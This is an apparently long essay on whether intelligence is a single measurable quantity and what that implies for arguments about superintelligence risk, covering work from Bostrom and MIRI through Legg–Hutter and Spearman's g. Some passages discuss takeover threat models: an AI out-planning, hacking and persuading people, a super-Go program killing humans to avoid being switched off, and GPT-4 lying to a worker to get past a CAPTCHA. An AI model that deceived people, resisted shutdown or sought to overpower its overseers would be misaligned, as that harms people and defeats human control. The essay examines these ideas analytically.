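Hoel wrote the essay at The Intrinsic Perspective in 2017 and later updated it. He contrasts two pictures of intelligence. In the "deistic" picture, intelligence is a dial that runs from rocks to a nearly all-knowing AI. In the "evolutionary" picture, each mind is adapted to a small part of the space of all possible problems, and many kinds of mind coexist. Hoel accepts that theorists can define a dial, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did with a formula that adds up an agent's performance across all problems, but he doubts anyone could build a mind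 that scores extremely high on it.

His analogy is an organism that outdoes every other organism in its own environment. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, survive harsher conditions than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can describe such an organism, but evolution could never produce it, because a change that helps in one environment usually hurts in another.

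Hoel also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that if an algorithm does better than average on some problems, it must do worse on others. In the coin-flip example from Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, if every possible sequence of ten flips is equally likely, any method of guessing the next flip will be right half the time on average, because after any run of flips, heads comes next in as many sequences as tails. Laplace's rule has an advantage only if biased coins are more common than this assumption implies.

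The real world is full of such patterns, so a method that finds them can do better across a wide range of real problems. Hoel accepts that the theorems cover all possible problems regardless of how likely each one is, and he relies on a looser principle that improvement in one area tends to make performance worse elsewhere.

A commenter on Hoel's essay wrote that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, which seems to me the right kind of test for that principle.

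There may be a limit past which any gain requires a loss somewhere else, but people could be far from it. System B could then go from 5 and 6 to 9 and 7 without giving anything up. The commenter added that software, unlike an animal's body, can rearrange itself for each new task.

Hoel's evidence from AI is also out of date. He cited work by the AI researcher Julian Togelius in which no program played well across a whole set of computer games. In his update, Hoel accepts that single systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects AI as general as a human within his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. Trade-offs surely exist somewhere, but neither Hoel nor Kelly shows that they begin near the human level.

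### Growth needs something that grows

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a narrower objection to Bostrom's book: Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single value and writes differential equations for its growth. Davis expects Bostrom to call this a simplification, but replies that the argument depends heavily on it, and that without it there is much less reason to expect a quick jump from human to superhuman intelligence.

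Bostrom calls the single scale a simplification. According to MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), he describes the equations as "intended for illustration only" and says that he could represent ability in many dimensions instead. That answers the charge that he believes intelligence is a single quantity, but his model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, still depends on a single quantity that can double. Without one, progress might still be fast, but the equation gives no reason to think so.

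Davis accepts that processing speed, brain size and memory are real quantities, but he argues that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, so doubling a machine's memory does not necessarily double its intelligence. He also says that running faster only saves time, because if machine B is ten times as fast as machine A, A can do anything B can do by taking ten times as long. This is true of what the machines can eventually do, but it is less reassuring in a contest, where the slower one may not have enough time.

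Davis also questions whether distances on the scale show how hard AI is to engineer. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Bostrom that the distance between Einstein and a "village idiot" is small compared with that between a human and a mouse, but he says it doesn't follow that AI will need much less time to cover it. Exceptional minds are rare, so researchers know less about what made Einstein special than about the abilities that all people share.

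*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* traces the problem to the word "intelligence", which it says Bostrom uses in three ways:

- *Range of abilities*: being able to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do.
- *Single quantity*: a measurable amount of general mental effectiveness.
- *Planning skill*: being good at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

The argument for self-improvement starts from the fact that building AI is a cognitive task. A machine with the full range of human abilities, at a higher level than ours, would therefore be better at it than we are. But a range of abilities is not a single variable that can increase itself, so the machine might have to improve many separate skills, each in its own way and in the right balance. If intelligence were instead a single quantity, it could increase itself, but we would need another reason to think that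 a machine with a lot of it would be good at building AI.

For each meaning, the *Critique* rates the likelihood of four steps in Bostrom's case, including the one where the AI gains "superpowers" such as hacking and strategy.

| Step in Bostrom's case | Range of abilities | Single quantity | Planning skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid rise to superintelligence | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
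| AI gains all the superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| AI has absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| AI never changes its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column in the *Critique*'s table has all four steps rated likely, which the *Critique* considers fatal to Bostrom's argument. But the ratings are one author's judgements, and some are hard to defend. If the single quantity is general mental effectiveness, a machine with an enormous amount of it should be good at hacking and strategy. The rating "highly unlikely" makes sense only if the quantity is something narrower, like skill at IQ tests. A commenter pointed out that an AI could improve several abilities at once, so a rapid rise would not require a single quantity. The *Critique* is right that Bostrom needs to say which meaning of "intelligence" he is using at each step, but its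 table doesn't prove that the steps are incompatible.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the most developed version of the objection. They define general intelligence much as the defenders do, by the variety of goals and environments a system can handle. To turn that into a number, someone would have to divide all cognitive work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure performance on each and combine the results, perhaps with a penalty for doing very badly at something important. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 while another, about equally plausible, gave a very different figure, and we would have no way to tell which was right.

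They also object to using "human-level" intelligence as a landmark on the scale. The standard changes over time. Chess once seemed a high point of the human mind, but it lost that status when machines mastered it. The standard also favours what people happen to be good at, and we would seem unintelligent if judged by the tasks dolphins do well. We cannot sense electric fields in water, communicate by echolocation or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

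How much this matters depends on whether abilities rise and fall together. If A scored 9 and 8 on two abilities and B scored 5 and 4, A would rank higher whatever the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, saying that a single number loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. The strength of these correlations is an empirical question that the definition of intelligence cannot settle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think they are weak across species and, to some extent, within them, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several distinct intelligences.

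They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", in which abilities are uneven. AI systems have a different structure from brains and did not evolve to find food or mates, so there is little reason to expect them to have the same combination of abilities as us. Even within one field, a strange intelligence may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that hardly any person would make.

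The standard examples are pictures that researchers have altered so slightly that people see no difference, but that image-recognition programs then mislabel. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. On this account, the programs make these errors because they use an unfamiliar method, not because they have no real grasp of what they classify, as some critics concluded.

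Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if intelligence were a single scale, a program that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would have to be far below us. But if intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake shows only that the program has a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

The contrast is too sharp, since someone who believes in a single scale can also allow for occasional lapses, just as a brilliant person can misspell a word. But the practical advice is sound. A system that makes an absurd error may still have great ability elsewhere, and one that scores high on an IQ test may lack broad ability. Judging overall ability by one task is more reliable for people, because we know roughly which human abilities go together.

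The objection is therefore less reassuring than Kelly and Bundy suggest. A machine that could not count reliably might still be exceptional at something dangerous. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes today's chatbots as "savant systems", superhuman at some things and deficient at others. Schneider warns that people who don't expect superintelligence until AI becomes just like us may be caught off guard.

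Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI systems are built differently from us. This is a separate claim, because a mind can have a strange profile of abilities and still be above the human level on every dimension.

### Realists and pluralists

How far to take the objection depends on what one thinks intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two opposing positions. Realists hold that one universal process makes any system intelligent, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists hold that there are many such processes, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that comparing the intelligence of different systems is impossible or meaningless. *On the Measure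 of a Model* (2025) traces the dispute back to a controversy between the psychologists Charles Spearman and Godfrey Thomson, and finds little agreement since.

Pluralists and realists disagree about what to conclude from how desert ants navigate. An ant crossing featureless ground finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has gone and in which directions. In a forest, it would do better to use landmarks. Pluralists conclude that different ways of navigating suit different places and that none is best overall. Realists answer that both methods are approximate solutions to the same problem, planning a good path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that "planning a path" is a description we impose on an animal that has no such problem in mind.

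The realists have the stronger argument about prediction. We can ask how often an ant gets home in the desert and in the forest without knowing what the ant has in mind. But combining those two success rates into one score still requires weights. Even realism, as Oldenburg and colleagues describe it, does not require that all systems can be ranked on a single scale, because different systems might be the best possible with different resources.

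Pluralism has its own difficulty. If being intelligent means having ways of thinking that work in one's own environment, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent no longer distinguishes it from the others. Oldenburg and colleagues accept this and suggest that pluralists ask about other properties instead, such as how efficient a system is or how dangerous it is to others. This gives pluralists a way to compare systems, but it also revives the original worry, because they can ask whether a machine could defeat people without saying whether it is more intelligent than they are.

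The two camps also read the same evidence differently. When larger AI models improve on many tests at once, realists see one capacity growing, while pluralists see developers getting better at the tests they chose. Realists tend to worry about superintelligence, and pluralists about harms in particular settings, such as biased decisions in criminal justice or the loss of jobs. Oldenburg and colleagues present these as tendencies along a spectrum, and many people hold mixed views. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, for example, reject any single scale but say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, which a strict pluralist could not say.

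### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

A related objection concerns the step from great ability to harm. That step usually relies on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
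2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about *general intelligence*, the kind people have, but more of it. The second is about *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

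Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. Suppose it means general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, decide that some are bad and change them. A machine that far exceeds us in virtually every domain should be able to do the same, so we cannot assume that it would keep its original goal.

Suppose instead that it is instrumental intelligence. A chess program searches for good moves, but it has no information about anything beyond the board and is not dangerous. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, for example that more computing power or the death of its opponent would help it win. Müller and Cannon call this changing the "frame" of a problem and consider it a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide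 that a battle is not worth winning.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary super-Go program. Those who fear such a machine expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why it would realise the first two things but not the third. They still think that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they say that they may be wrong about the argument as a whole.

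In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagines a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Someone asks it to consider protecting ecosystems instead. The machine can judge which goal is better only by the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching goals would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so after considering the question, it keeps its original goal.

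In discussing the Go program, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a statement from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought that we can. But greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, because it helps a mind avoid false ones. For example, a more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, is false for this machine, so its failure to reach that conclusion does not show an arbitrary limit on its insight.

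Häggström allows for exceptions. A paperclip maker would agree to change its goal if a stronger AI offered it a mountain of paperclips in return, since that would produce the most paperclips. More seriously, there may be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and feel bound to obey. Häggström doubts this, but he concedes that his reply would fail if it were true, and that the reply is partly circular because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal. He adds that even objective morality might not save us if it favoured replacing people with something happier.

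A machine can widen its frame in two ways. It can consider more *means*, as when a chess program learns that electricity and opponents exist, or it can question its *ends*. A machine needs only the first to be dangerous. Müller and Cannon are right that a program confined to the board is harmless, but it lacks only knowledge of the world, which it could gain without doubting that winning is what matters. Their objection succeeds only if a machine that considers enough means will also come to revise its ends, and they rely on the example of humans to show that it will.

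In a footnote, Häggström calls intelligence multidimensional, and he does not defend the single-scale view. He says that increasing intelligence means raising it on at least one dimension without lowering it on any other. By that rule, raising system A's scores from 9 and 3 to 9 and 4 is an increase, whatever weights one gives the two dimensions. Replacing A with B, or B with A, is not an increase, because each system scores higher than the other on one dimension. The rule gives "amplify" a definite meaning without a common scale, but it provides no way to measure the size of an increase.

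## The reply that danger does not need a single scale

Many people who warn about superintelligence agree with the critics that intelligence is not a single quantity. They think it could be dangerous anyway.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes this position in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI agrees that intelligence is not a simple scalar quantity. It also accepts that more hardware will not always make an AI smarter, that greater intelligence will not always bring greater power, and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But it sees no reason why any of these limits should lie near the human level. Animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet people far outdo chimpanzees, and MIRI concludes that a similar "qualitative gap" could open between AI and people.

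The comparison with chimpanzees shows that one species can become far more powerful than another without a common scale of intelligence, but it doesn't show how likely this is to happen again. Davis pointed out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. He asked whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. MIRI replied in 2015 that a machine's advantages, such as a speed perhaps a million times that of a brain, have little in common with the differences between mammals. This is a fair answer to Davis, but it also weakens the chimpanzee comparison, because humans and chimpanzees are both mammals.

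### Better on every task

In the critics' example, system A scored 9 in mathematics and 3 in negotiation, system B scored 5 and 6, and nobody could rank them without choosing weights. We can add a system C, which scores 10 and 8.

Let w be the weight on mathematics, somewhere between 0 and 1, so that negotiation has the weight 1 − w. C's lead over A is

w(10 − 9) + (1 − w)(8 − 3) = 5 − 4w,

which is always between 1 and 5. C's lead over B is

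w(10 − 5) + (1 − w)(8 − 6) = 2 + 3w,

which is always between 2 and 5. C therefore wins under every weighting.

Changing the units makes no difference. If examiners double the marks for negotiation, C has 10 and 16, A has 9 and 6, and B has 5 and 12, so C still leads on both tasks. C also wins if we judge each system by its weakest ability. We can rank C first knowing only which system did better at each task.

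The size of C's lead does depend on the weights, so we still cannot say that C is twice as intelligent as A. A and B also remain unranked.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses this idea against Kelly, who had called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. Russell answers that a machine could exceed people in every relevant dimension of intelligence, which would make it smarter than us even by Kelly's standards. He admits that this is a rather strong assumption.

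The condition that a machine beat people at every task gets harder to meet as the list of tasks grows. Suppose a machine has a 99% chance of beating people at any given task, independent of its results on the others. Its chance of beating them at all of a hundred tasks is about 37%, and at all of a thousand tasks it is less than 1 in 20,000. The odds are better if the machine's abilities tend to rise together, but a single lasting weakness would still keep it from meeting the condition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect such weaknesses to last, partly because developers have limited data and cannot train a system to match every human capacity.

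MIRI relaxes the condition in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. If one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, there is no obvious way to say which is smarter, but it seems silly to call them equally smart if one is better at a single thing and the other is better at two thousand.

If all the leads are the same size, a critic could still rank me first, but only by giving my one skill more weight than the other two thousand put together, which few people would find reasonable. But the number of skills depends on how we divide them. Someone could split novel-writing into plot, dialogue, description and hundreds of other parts, and my sister would gain hundreds of skills without writing any better. So the count alone can't settle the ranking, and MIRI ultimately relies on importance, saying that AI only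 has to surpass people at skills "of immense practical importance".

### Better on the tasks that decide a conflict

Russell makes the same argument using chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, because they are not better at every task. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, which survive only because people allow it.

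To win a conflict with people, a machine may need to be better only at the tasks that decide it. Suppose a conflict depends on planning, hacking and persuasion. A machine scores 9, 9 and 8 on these, while people score 6, 5 and 7. The machine scores only 2 at composing music, where people score 8. Neither side is better at every task, and any overall ranking would depend on the weight given to music. In this conflict, music gets no weight because composing doesn't affect who wins.

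This reply answers the objection that every choice of weights is arbitrary. There may be no correct weights for intelligence in general, but in a particular contest, each skill's weight depends on how much it affects the outcome. These weights are facts, though people may not know them in advance, and they differ between contests. Persuasion might matter a great deal in a struggle for political influence and very little in a cyberattack that lasts ten minutes.

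Bostrom was already thinking about practical outcomes. MIRI quotes a passage in which he imagines a future AI with an IQ of 6,455. He says we would have no idea what it could do, since it might have special-purpose methods for answering test questions and not much else. He was more interested in the practical skills he called superpowers.

This reply risks being circular. If "decisive tasks" just means whatever tasks let a machine win, then a machine better at them would win by definition, and we learn nothing about real machines. MIRI notices that the link between intelligence and power is trivial in the same way if "intelligence" is only a name for a kind of power. To avoid the circle, defenders have to name the tasks first and then give reasons to think they are decisive.

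### Giving up the God-like claim

Kaura's early blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to both Kelly and Hoel. Kaura agrees with Kelly that no mind could solve every problem and that intelligence cannot be infinite, but argues that the list of problems that are trivial for an AI and impossible for us would not have to be very long to put us in serious trouble. Kaura also grants that there is little evidence for exponential growth, but says that steady or irregular growth could still become too fast for people to follow.

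Kaura accepts that trade-offs stop anyone from optimising everything at once, but denies that this protects us. Human brains had to run on little energy, fit through the birth canal and cope with life in a group. An artificial mind could avoid many of these demands and put the resources into predicting and influencing the world. Kaura adds that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, which we would not expect if every gain in one ability meant a loss in another.

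Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, agree that the scale need not be infinite. They argue similarly that even if intelligence is a messy collection of rules of thumb, each useful for one kind of task, a machine that mastered all of our rules of thumb would be dangerous.

MIRI's argument now assumes even less. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes superintelligence as "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction. The book's takeover story starts with AIs only slightly smarter than people, and MIRI allows that the best humans may still do better at a few tasks.

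These replies make the argument easier to defend, but they no longer support its original conclusion. They drop "without limit" from premise 3 and "every task" from premise 4, so the argument now describes a machine that is good enough at the right things to defeat us. Such a machine need not have anything like the powers of a god. Davis complained that Bostrom expected superintelligence to virtually eliminate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and to solve the problems of philosophy. An AI could overpower humanity and still be unable to do any of this. MIRI replies that Bostrom never claimed superintelligence would be omnipotent.

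The weaker claim also leaves more room for defence. Nobody could prepare for an opponent that was better at everything by an unlimited margin. But if the danger comes from a few skills above some finite level, people can try to raise the level needed to cause harm, for example by making computer systems harder to break into.

### Which abilities would be enough

Kaura admits that we don't know very well which skills would let an AI overpower people, and says that human-style thinking is probably not the best set of skills for doing so. Bostrom's list of superpowers is a reasonable starting point, but he arrived at it by reflection. It also leaves open how good an AI would have to be at each skill, and whether great strength in one could make up for weakness in another.

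MIRI expects AI to acquire whatever lets people, and not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities, but it doesn't list what that includes. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it admits that there is no mature formal theory of generality and that it can't quantify the challenges and environments a general mind can handle. It suggests judging generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows.

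Its example is two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her three routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, find a way around heavy traffic and even help design the streets of another town.

If an AI learned as Beth does, defenders of the reply would not need to know the decisive skills in advance, because the AI could learn whichever ones it lacked. But this brings back something close to premise 1, because the many skills would now depend on one ability to learn. The argument would need that ability to work about as well for persuasion and military strategy as for programming. Some skills may also take a long time to learn however good the learner is, because they can only be practised on real people and real events.

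### Why one system would have them all

A single scale would have explained why an AI that improved at programming also improved at everything else. Without one, defenders need another explanation. MIRI's 2015 reply to Davis puts five questions in place of the scale:

- Will the first superintelligence come from AI systems that improve themselves?
- How much of that improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that helps to improve itself?
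- Will the improvements speed up, or will they keep stalling?
- Will other important abilities rise as well, or will they lag far behind?
- How fast will all this happen?

The fourth question matters most here. An AI might find a long series of improvements to its programming without getting much better at physics or psychology. MIRI does not rule this out, but it reports Bostrom's view that a self-improving AI would choose to work on useful skills first, and would prefer electrical engineering to impressionist painting because building things helps with most goals. That explains why an AI would try to improve the decisive skills, but not why it would succeed at all of them.

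Defenders' main answer is that the same training methods raise many abilities at once. Scott Alexander makes this case in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), where he compares intelligence to strength. When we say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother, we mean that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling and many other things. We may not be able to say whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, but "strength" is still a useful word because the different kinds of strength usually go together, since arms and legs have similar muscles and belong to the same body.

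Alexander thinks mental abilities are correlated for similar reasons. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, which he compares with 0.76 for grip strength in a person's two hands. Chalmers had warned that such links between human abilities may not hold in machines, so Alexander's evidence about AI is more relevant. For years, many researchers tried to build expert knowledge of language or vision into their programs by hand, but larger networks with more computing power and data did better. This is the "bitter lesson", a phrase from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. OpenAI trained large general networks on text, and the networks improved at many kinds of tasks. Alexander expects this method to produce AI that is smarter than people in enough ways, though perhaps not in every way.

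MIRI's example is AlphaGo. A variant of its algorithm also broke records in chess and did very well at Atari video games. But the developers trained a separate network for each game, so the example shows that one method can produce many skills, not that one system will have them all. Large language models are better evidence, because a single trained model has many different skills. How closely those skills improve together is an empirical question.

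Investment may push in the same direction. A developer with a fixed budget gets the most from fixing whatever is holding the system back. Kaura adds that people will want a general system to interpret the output of all the specialised ones, so someone will build it as soon as they can. But developers invest in skills that customers want, such as programming and persuasive writing, which could also be useful in a conflict. There is no market for skill at escaping human control, and developers have reason to spend money on preventing it.

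A reader of Kaura's post argues that the same complexity makes it unlikely that one AI will suddenly pull ahead. If a mind has many specialised parts, the reader says, developers will improve them one at a time and build different AIs for different uses, so we should expect gradual progress and perhaps billions of AIs. The reader accepts that these AIs would still overtake people in time. Another reader expects cooperative AIs to share ideas, outgrow any AI that works alone and stop it from doing harm. Kaura replies that cooperation among AIs may not last, and that even if it does, it may not help us, because millions of people can cooperate with one another and still treat a hated minority terribly.

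Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, doubts that the danger requires a single system with all the abilities. She describes how OpenAI's language model GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites, by hiring a person to solve it and telling that person that it was visually impaired. She also thinks that uneven AI services from different companies could link up into "megasystems" that nobody designed and that could not be controlled with methods meant for one AI at a time. Together, the services might have every decisive ability even if each had serious weaknesses. But services from rival companies would have to work together well enough to overpower people, and they might just as easily interfere with one another.

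## Whether one number can measure general intelligence

Machines could defeat people in a conflict even if nobody can rank the two on a common scale. But claims about how fast or how far intelligence will grow require a quantity that can grow. In Bostrom's model, this quantity doubles, and Chalmers's proportionality thesis compares ratios of it.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a way to define how much intelligence any person, animal or machine has. They wanted an absolute measure because an IQ score only compares a person with a group. They started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, took the common core to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote a formula for that ability.

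### Legg and Hutter's formula

In the formula, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Almost any game, test or practical problem can take this form.

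The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where:

- π is the agent, meaning its complete rule for choosing what to do next.
- μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter limit to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
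- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.

The weights make the measure follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. IQ tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter likewise want agents to score well for favouring simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

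The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A basic program that records which actions have paid off scores higher because it can exploit some pattern in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. They suggest that people may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from our senses.

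Two features of the formula fit badly with premise 3. The first is that no score can exceed 1, so intelligence on this scale cannot grow without limit. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment before each action. No real computer could run it.

Running a program a thousand times faster also doesn't change its score, because the environment waits for each move. Davis's point that speed only saves time is therefore exactly true on this measure, and the measure leaves out speed, one of the main advantages that the argument attributes to machines.

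### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Drawing a circle might take a short command in one language and a page of code in another. To define complexity, theorists must choose a *reference machine*, a computer that can run any program and whose language they use to measure length.

The choice of machine matters little for complexity itself. A program can always translate from one machine's language to the other's, so switching machines lengthens no description by more than the length of the translator. But a fixed number of extra bits changes the weights by up to a fixed factor, which can be enormous. With a 100-bit translator, a weight could change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than a million trillion trillion.

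A small change in description lengths can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A earns 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in another, while system B earns 0.5 and 0.6. If the first environment takes 10 bits to describe and the second takes 12, the first counts four times as much, and A beats B by 3.9 to 2.6. If another reference machine swaps the two lengths, B wins by 2.9 to 2.1. Choosing a reference machine therefore raises the critics' old problem of how to weight mathematics against negotiation.

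Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Hutter later helped to prove how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a badly chosen machine can put AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, near the bottom:

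1. Find out which action AIXI takes first.
2. Describe an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight.

AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter used a related construction to show that any program, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine.

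Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried judging machines by how easily they could imitate one another, but found that the calculation had no solution. Theorists could instead require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but they would then have to choose the standard.

These proofs show that mathematics alone cannot determine the weights. But because they rely on machines built to give perverse results, they do not show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change whether people rank as more intelligent than mice.

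Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent is better than another on every task if the tasks include all computable environments. Whenever two agents behave differently, some computable environment leads them to the first point where they differ, then rewards one forever and punishes the other. Russell's machine that exceeds people in every relevant dimension is therefore possible only because he limits the claim to relevant dimensions. Premise 4 needs a similar limit, since it is false if "every task" includes tasks designed to punish whatever the machine does.

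### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Hoel used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that a mind cannot be good at everything. The theorem for optimisation concerns an algorithm that searches a finite list of candidates, each with an unknown value, by checking them one at a time. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition. All search algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of problems if and only if:

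- every problem in the set is equally likely, and
- the set is *closed under permutation*, which means that shuffling the values among the candidates always gives another problem in the set.

Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes. Moving the prize to another box gives another of the three possible problems, so the set of problems is closed under permutation. If all three are equally likely, a searcher opens two boxes on average, whatever the order. But if the prize is in box 1 half the time and in each of the others a quarter of the time, a searcher who starts with box 1 opens 1.75 boxes on average, while one who leaves it until last opens 2.25.

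Real problems usually have more structure than this. A bridge with slightly thicker beams is about as strong as the original, so an engineer who finds a good design can look for better designs among similar ones. Shuffling the strengths among all possible designs would destroy that pattern. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

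They also point out that very few sets of problems meet the condition. If each of ten boxes is either full or empty, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of problems, of which only 2¹¹ are closed under permutation. But a set that barely fails the condition might give the best algorithm only a tiny advantage, so how much structure the problems share matters more than how few sets meet the condition.

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) argues against treating all problems as equally likely, because the vast majority would be almost random. For example, fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits can be compressed by more than ten bits. If a computer program generated the problem, weights like Legg and Hutter's are more reasonable because they favour structured problems.

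The theorem therefore rules out an optimiser that beats all others on average when every conceivable problem counts equally. Premise 2 requires only an optimiser that works across the domains of our world. Its success would still depend on how well its assumptions match the world, and the theorem does not establish how close that match could be.

### The general factor in people

Psychologists have used test results to look for a single measure of intelligence. In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics, along with their ability to tell musical notes apart. Children who did well at one tended to do well at the others. Legg and Hutter report wide agreement that standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing, which is stable over time and predicts academic performance.

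Spearman explained the pattern by supposing that each score depends partly on a *general factor*, or g, and partly on something specific to the test. A test's *loading* is its correlation with g. If two tests have only g in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings.

Suppose three tests correlate with each other at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 fit these correlations exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a test's loading is the share of the differences in its scores that g accounts for, which is 81% for the first test and 49% for the third. Psychologists can estimate a person's g by averaging their scores, with more weight on tests that have higher loadings.

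A single factor can usually be fitted to three tests, so a proper check needs a much larger set. One factor fits a larger set fairly well, but psychologists generally add narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability.

The simplest explanation of g is a single capacity that every mental task uses. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern of correlations could arise without a general ability. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small, unrelated processes, and each test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 processes, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would find a general factor with a loading of about 0.71 on every test, even though no process is general.

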